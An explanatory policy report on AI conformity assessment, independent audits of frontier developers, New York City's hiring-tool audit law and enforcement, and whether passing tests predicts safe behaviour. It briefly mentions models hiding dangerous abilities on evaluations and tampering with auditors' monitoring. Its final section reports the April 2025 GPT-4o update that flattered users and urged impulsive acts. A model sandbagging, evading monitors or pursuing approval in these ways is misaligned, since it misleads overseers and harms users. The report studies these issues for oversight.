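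Self-assessment is fastest because there is no queue, although preparing the documents may take months. The FDA's target applies to 510(k) clearances, and the total wait can be much longer when reviewers ask for more data. China's totals show that its regulator can handle many applications, but not how long applicants waited or how many gave up.

Official fees are a small part of the cost for most companies. In the year to September 2026, the FDA's standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) application, $173,782 for a De Novo request and $579,272 for premarket approval. A large clinical trial can cost far more than any of these. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the EU's rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. Those estimates predate the standards, so they may be too low. In China,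 much of the cost comes from maintaining question banks and filters and paying staff to monitor the service.

None of the three systems gives the public enough information to judge a product. The FDA's summaries are the most useful when they are complete, but many leave out basic facts about the test. The EU's database should list how accurate a provider says its tool is, but not the evidence for that claim. A Chinese filing number shows that a service went through the process, but not how it scored. The rules can also be hard to access in Europe, because the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is available only to people who buy it, while China's standard is free online.

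### Paperwork or outside assessors

Critics can fairly say that self-assessment rewards good paperwork more than good products. Suppose one company tests its CV screener on 20 groups and finds that it scores older applicants too low. The company has to record the problem, fix it and perhaps delay the sale. A competitor tests only for differences between men and women, finds none and reports no problems. Both tools get the same CE marking, but the less careful company gets it sooner. An authority might later find the second company's testing inadequate, but by then employers would have used the tool on real applicants.

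According to the AI Act's preamble, the EU accepted this because professional certifiers have experience with product safety but much less with the risks of software that affects people's rights. The law therefore limits outside assessment of listed uses, at least at first. If every hiring tool, exam scorer and credit model needed a certificate from one of a few qualified bodies, good products would be delayed along with bad ones, and the delay would hurt start-ups more than large companies. An outside assessor would also spend much of its time reading the provider's own documents.

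The shortage of assessors is a better argument for using them selectively than for leaving them out. An authority could pick one in 20 self-assessed tools at random and send it to an outside body before sale. With 400 hiring tools on the way to market, that would mean 20 assessments, and every provider would have some reason to prepare for one. The authority could also concentrate on tools that will score the most applicants.

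The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring software and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. That condition is partly circular, because notified bodies have little reason to train assessors for hiring software while no provider needs their services.

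## Independent audits and the people who carry them out

Europe has too few qualified assessors to examine every high-risk product, and the United States will soon need many more outside examiners too. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large companies that develop frontier models, and six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor can find out things that a tester usually can't, such as whether a company skipped a safety test because it was in a hurry, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

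### How an audit works

A developer's safety framework might promise that two outside teams will try to break the safeguards on every new model before release. An auditor would first turn this promise into criteria, which are questions with definite answers, such as whether two teams did the work, whether both came from outside the developer, and whether they finished before the release. A promise of "appropriate testing" would give the auditor almost nothing to check. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims about their safeguards are often this vague.

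The auditor then needs access to the teams' reports, the record of the release decision and the staff who made it. Because a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, the company may insist that the auditor read the documents in its offices and make no copies. If the company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

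Auditors collect evidence by reading records, interviewing people and repeating some of the company's tests. They seldom have time to check everything, so they take samples. If a company released 40 models and updates in a year and skipped the promised testing for four of them, an auditor who checked ten at random would have about a 30 percent chance of missing all four. Checking 20 would reduce that to about 5 percent. The auditor should choose the sample, since a company that chose it could leave out the four releases that missed testing.

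Next, the auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and writes up the findings. The company normally gets a chance to correct factual errors, which is fair but also lets it argue for milder wording. The auditor has to decide which failures matter, because a test report filed a day late is much less serious than a test that never happened.

Finally, the company or the auditor publishes the results, usually without trade secrets and security details. Readers need to know what the auditor examined as well as what they concluded. A favourable report on one model is weak evidence about the company's other models.

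### Keeping a promise and being safe

An audit of this kind shows whether the company kept its promises, but not whether they were adequate. A company that promised only an afternoon of testing by one employee would pass if it did that. Compliance audits therefore give companies a reason to promise less. They still have some value, because they make it harder for a company to quietly drop a safety measure when a competitor is about to release a better model.

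An auditor needs a standard for acceptable risk to judge whether a model is safe enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed it, considering the likelihood and size of both.

Accepting a model only if its benefits exceed its expected harm is sensible, but it would be very hard to do in practice. Suppose a model brings $500 million a year in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 each year, the expected annual loss is $100 million and the model is acceptable, but at one in 100 the loss is $1 billion and it is not. Auditors probably can't distinguish these two cases with today's tests, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

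Audits also differ from pre-release checks in their timing. If a developer releases a model in January and has its yearly audit in December, the findings may improve the next model but will come too late for early users of the January model. But a check before each release can miss problems that arise between releases, such as weaker security or staff using unreleased models in risky ways.

Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the timing of audits on how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happened, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically. They would also list the conditions each finding depended on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed significantly.

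### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. The auditor also examines the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements where appropriate.

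The auditor must have relevant expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The last requirement may mean little at first, because standards for auditing frontier models are new. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a version with sensitive details removed. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

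Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could show regulators where to look and be used as evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing how legal privilege might apply. These uses are one of the main benefits of an audit for the public, but they also give the company a reason to prefer an auditor who asks narrow questions and writes cautiously.

California has taken a voluntary approach with SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law provides for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the system, which includes requirements on these organisations' expertise, methods and independence.

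An earlier version of the bill separated compliance from safety more clearly than most audit rules do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June text, describes a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond it. Ordinary auditors could check the minimum standard, but a verification organisation would have to show that it could judge the advanced one. Under that version, failing to meet a standard did not by itself create liability.

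A company might volunteer for an audit if its customers or insurers gave it credit for the result. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer, so a voluntary system will probably miss many of the products that most need an audit.

The June text of SB 813 depended on a second bill, AB 1405, for a register of AI auditors. An auditor could lose its registration for misrepresenting results, hiding a conflict of interest or keeping poor records. A register would help a hospital or employer check that an auditor was genuine, but registration would be weak evidence of quality unless the state actually removed bad auditors.

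SB 1119 is a California bill on children and companion chatbots. Lawmakers call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, then went to the governor. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the bill requires a company to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It also requires independent audits of the company's compliance, with the findings going to the state attorney general.

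The two requirements work well together because the company can do the first assessment quickly itself, but knows that an outsider may later ask to see the work. An auditor could check, for example, whether the company had tested long conversations about self-harm and fixed the failures it found. The audit would be less useful if it only confirmed that a risk assessment existed.

### The proposed federal audits

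The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Every year, a "large" frontier developer would hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own framework. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The federal government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising very little.

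These thresholds would also cover some start-ups whose revenue is too low for the Illinois audit, but neither would cover a company with no sales.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models that only its own staff used. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held.

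The licensed organisation would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to get bad news removed before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, so the government would keep the power to stop a release.

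A company that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The verification organisation would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them, but immunity also removes a reason to be careful.

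The bill relies on licensing to replace that reason. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This would punish careless approval, but it might also encourage auditors to protect themselves by recommending dozens of fixes, leaving the company to work out which ones mattered.

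### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

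The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block the release of frontier models that fail safety tests by qualified outsiders.

The companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

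The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which is awkward. An auditor could use that month to help make the standards specific enough to check, but it would then be judging its own work.

Auditors have also complained that the accord lacks rules for their profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside review of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

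These auditors have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and strict accreditation requirements would keep out some of its competitors. But without common rules, audits can also become a "market for lemons", where buyers can't easily tell good audits from bad ones and the cheapest auditor has an advantage.

| Rule | Compulsory? | Who is audited | What the auditor judges |
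|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes, from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the law |
| California SB 813 | No | Companies that volunteer | The safety risks of an AI system |
| Adam's Law, as passed by the legislature | Yes | Companies that run companion chatbots | Compliance with the law |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, if enacted | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the company's own framework |
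| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment | Yes, if enacted | Very large frontier developers | Whether safety measures are adequate |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Whether internal controls work |

### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

Outsiders can learn a good deal just by using a product. In 2020, Twitter users compared photos cropped by the site's tool and noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, which Twitter later confirmed. But public use shows only what the finished product does in the situations people happen to try. It can't show what a chatbot would do if someone got past its filters, or whether the company knew about a fault before release.

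Auditors with access to the inside of a model can learn some things that its replies don't show. They can study which parts of the model become active as it works on a problem. If a model did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, these patterns might help them determine whether it lacked the ability or was hiding it, though the methods are still unreliable. Auditors can also train a copy of the model further to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove.

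Auditors can learn things from company records that they could not learn from the model alone. Release checklists and emails can show that managers overruled a safety team. Test logs can show that a company ran an evaluation five times and published only the best result. Records of computer use might even reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. A higher level means the auditor has better evidence, not that the company is safer, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

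| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Versions of one system, with and without filters, and some internal documents | Differences between the documents and what staff really do |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Secret training runs and problems outside the sample |
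| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and safety records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus computer hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would be useful, but the auditor would have taken much of what the company said on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor would also check that customers use the same model the auditor examined.

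In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, but only with large investments, and they were unsure about both dates.

The White House accord doesn't specify how much access auditors should get, so an AAL-1 audit could satisfy it. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed organisations a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which could support an audit at AAL-2 or higher. Cost should not be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue.

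Finding enough qualified auditors will be hard. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. METR, for example, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Several of the paper's contributors work for such groups, which would gain from more demand for audits, but a shortage would be unsurprising in such a new field. Krywko also warns, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

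### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company never offers a bribe or asks for a false report. The company can hire someone else next year. In frontier AI, it can also stop giving the auditor early access to new models, which may hurt a research group more than losing the fee.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to tie payment for the yearly audit to its results, and would forbid developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other. These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an audit firm's revenue comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent. AI audit specialists would find that hard to meet, because a firm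 that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17 percent of its revenue from each.

Large firms with many other clients avoid that problem but may have different conflicts. Anthropic has picked Accenture for third-party safety evaluations, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026). Accenture has plenty of other revenue, but much of its business is advising companies on technology, including AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping audits strictly separate from consulting.

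Concern for reputation can keep auditors careful, but only if bad audits are discovered and clients want an honest auditor. Defenders of the usual arrangement, in which the company chooses its own auditor, can argue that if an auditor approves a model that then causes a disaster, people will trust its next report much less. They can also argue that the company may know best which specialists it needs.

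The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of a different system in 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the others under the old one.

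Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians visited some of the factories soon afterwards to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

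This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about which change to copy, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

The results probably carry over best to audits of hiring tools. An auditor calculates selection rates from data, and a second auditor can repeat the calculation, just as a second technician can measure the same chimney again. The calculations don't require rare skills, so there could also be enough auditors to assign them at random.

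Frontier models are harder to audit than factories. A second team can rerun a cyberattack test on the same version of a model, but it can't measure whether a board of directors took a warning seriously enough. Assigning auditors at random might also send a biology specialist to judge a company's computer security. And the regulator in Gujarat could punish factories for pollution, whereas companies face no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor hired under the White House accord.

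Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to hire qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. They don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence comparing the options, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under Illinois's law and the White House accord, the company still hires its own auditor.

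The FRONTIER Act includes something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. The government could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to reproduce or confirm earlier findings. For these assessments to have a similar effect, the government would need to order them at random as well as after an incident, and use a different auditor.

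## Whether the rules are followed and enforced

The most evidence on whether companies obey audit rules comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. More than three years later, nobody knows how many employers are breaking the law.

### What New York City requires of employers

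An employer that uses a covered tool to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates across sexes, racial or ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer has to offer another way of being assessed only where some other law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the notice as informing candidates of a right to opt out, but that right is limited to those cases.

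New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool selects women at half the rate of men and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The law's duties fall on employers, not vendors, because most vendors are based outside the city and beyond its powers.

The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. To be covered, the tool must "substantially assist" or replace human judgement, which means that the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same tool and choose people by its score, their experience and a phone interview. An employer that counts the score for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each needs an audit, while one that counts all three equally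 doesn't. Applicants can't see how either employer weights the score.

This loophole was controversial before the law took effect. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studied the public comments on the city's final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did.

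### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added large internship providers and some employers already known to have published audits, and chose 391 at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

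The study found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. These rates may not apply to employers in general, because Cornell graduates mostly take professional jobs and the list included employers with known audits.

The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues give seven reasons a search might find nothing, and only some involve a violation.

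| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
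| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That may not have helped applicants, since the people who took over the decisions could be more biased than the software.

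Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later tried to collect every public audit and had found 44 reports by early November 2024. That total isn't directly comparable with the 18 audits, which came from a sample, but it is small for a city with many thousands of employers.

The published results may be better than those for the market as a whole. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.80, the usual warning level in American employment law. But auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the study began, though this may have been because it stopped using the tool.

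Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, because an applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine. The threat of such lawsuits was also supposed to make employers act on the audits, since the city doesn't punish bias under this law. If the Trump administration removes the federal protection against unintentional discrimination, which Burrows says it is attacking, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad audit, but also less reason to fix the tool.

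### Problems with the audits themselves

Even a published audit may not follow the rules. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Employers often don't hold the data they need, and some interviewees said vendors had been reluctant to hand it over. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", but denied doing so. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let an auditor leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, if the report discloses the omission.

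The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, but interviewees said it still happened, often from people's names. One client had no data on gender and assumed half its applicants were women because about half the population is. Such guesses can hide bias completely, because randomly labelling applicants "male" or "female" gives the two groups roughly the same selection rate however unfair the tool is.

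Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Groves and colleagues interviewed a small group, and 25 of the 42 people they invited did not take part. But most of the interviewees earned money from the law, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

### How the city looked for violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 but mostly waits for complaints before acting. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

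The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Although these were only potential violations, the large difference suggests that the department's checks were poor. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so this check could not have caught an employer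 that had published nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because to make a useful complaint, a rejected applicant would have to know that the employer used a tool, suspect that it influenced the decision enough for the law to apply, notice that the audit was missing, and then get past the helpline.

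The sources disagree about whether the department can look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the Comptroller found the department has this power but rarely uses it. The department's check of the 32 companies suggests it can at least examine public documents on its own initiative.

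The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The changes it accepted should help applicants who complain, but they do little about violations that nobody reports.

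### A more active regulator in 2026

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns businesses to list the hiring tools they use and prepare for questions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

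The department can get results when it pursues a case. In July 2026 it announced settlements under worker protection laws other than Local Law 144, with Walgreens and three other companies to pay $2.1 million to more than 1,600 workers and over $218,000 in penalties and costs (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mamdani Administration Recovers $2.3 Million for Workers in Major Labor Rights Crackdown*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions under Local Law 144 as rare, and it is too early to tell whether the new leadership will bring more.

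The City Council is also considering a package of AI bills. Their enforcement measures include fines, private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers, according to Tomkowitz's testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, objects that some bills would punish companies for missing standards that don't exist yet.

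The package may not change Local Law 144, but letting applicants sue or rewarding whistleblowers could strengthen it. Applicants can't currently sue under it, and even if they could, most wouldn't know that the employer had broken it. Whistleblower rewards might work better, because a recruiter knows how much weight the tool's score gets.

### Powers in Europe, the states and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, much stronger powers than New York City has. An authority can demand a provider's documents and test data, and in some cases its source code. If it finds that a hiring tool breaks the rules and endangers people's rights, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the tool, normally within 15 working days. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the tool in its own country. It can also order changes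 to a tool that meets all the requirements but is still dangerous.

An authority can overrule a provider that wrongly exempts its own tool, and can fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules. In New York, by contrast, the employer's decision usually goes unchallenged. But an authority has to review an exemption to find out that it is wrong, and many EU countries were late in setting up their authorities.

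The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests for information, have models evaluated, and require a developer to reduce a model's risks or take it off the market.

| Rules | Who enforces them | Maximum fine | Cases by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | City department | $1,500 per violation per day | Enforcement actions rare |
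| EU, hiring tools | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None, because the duties start in December 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No publicly known fine |
| California, frontier models | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty |
| New York State, frontier models | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because the law starts in January 2027 |

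The EU caps fines at the higher of the two figures for a large company, and at the lower one for a small company that sells hiring tools. A small vendor with €10 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €300,000, while a model developer with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

In California, the attorney general can act when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, but penalties are limited to $1 million, which is low for such companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit with access to internal records costs about as much, so a developer could treat an occasional penalty as a business expense. Illinois also relies on its attorney general to enforce its frontier AI law, which has no cases yet because it takes effect in January 2027. The White House accord has no penalties.

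Regulators that approve products before sale can enforce their rules more easily, because selling without permission is itself a violation. The FDA can go to court to seize an unauthorised medical device or stop its sale. China's internet regulator can order a chatbot provider to correct violations, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses.

### Making a violation easier to find

For an employer in New York City, the risk of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A single violation lasting all year could bring fines of up to $547,500. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the employer has a 1 percent chance of having to pay the maximum. Its expected fine is about $5,500, so it saves money by skipping the audit. Doubling the fine would raise that only to about $11,000. If the city instead checked one employer in 20 at random and caught every violation, the expected fine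 would be about $27,000, and the audit would be cheaper.

The true cost of complying may be higher, because publishing a bad result could lead to a lawsuit. The fine is also uncertain, because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If each applicant counted as a violation, an employer with 10,000 applicants could owe at least $5 million. The city could make the law more of a deterrent just by defining what counts as a violation.

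Random checks would work only if inspectors could easily tell which employers needed an audit. Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then pay to audit tools that hardly affect their decisions. But an inspector could tell whether an audit was required by looking at the software, without finding out how much weight each recruiter gave the score.

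A public register would help too. In China, an app built on a filed chatbot must display the filing or registration number, so a missing number may be a sign of a problem. New York has no central list of audits, so a missing audit is hard to interpret. Wright et al. and Groves et al. both recommend creating a central collection of audits.

The city could go further and ask large employers to register every tool that ranks applicants, including those they consider exempt, with a short explanation. Employers that hid an audit would then have to lie to the city or admit that they use the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2026) says it began 2026 with a "compliance blitz" of notices reminding various industries of their legal duties. A similar letter could ask employers which hiring tools they use and where they have published the audits.

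## Whether passing a test predicts safe behaviour in use

Strict enforcement helps users only if the tests can tell safe products from unsafe ones. How much a pass should reassure a reasonable person depends on what share of unsafe products the test catches, and on how common safe products were in the first place. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

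P(safe given pass) = P(safe) × P(pass given safe) ÷ P(pass)

If 800 of 1,000 products are safe and 95 percent of those pass a test, 760 safe products pass. How well a pass predicts safe behaviour then depends on how many of the 200 unsafe products also pass.

| Share of unsafe products the test catches | Safe products that pass | Unsafe products that pass | Chance that a product is safe if it passed |
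|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| 50% | 760 | 100 | 88% |
| 5% | 760 | 190 | 80% |

The test in the last row fails safe and unsafe products equally often, so passing it doesn't make a product more likely to be safe. A test that catches half of the unsafe products is better, but nearly 12 percent of the products that pass it are still unsafe. A second test helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If two tests each independently catch half of the unsafe products, a product that passes both has about a 94 percent chance of being safe. If both tests miss the same products, the chance stays at about 88 percent.

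For most AI tests, nobody knows what share of unsafe products they catch. To find out, researchers would have to follow many products after release, including ones that failed the test, and companies seldom release those.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

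OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

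Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's chat behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

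Some of the experts who tried OpenAI's GPT‑4o update by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against several sets of good test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The user trials were not a fully independent check, because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the update. The trials therefore partly measured how well the model pleased users, which it had been trained to do. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

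By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

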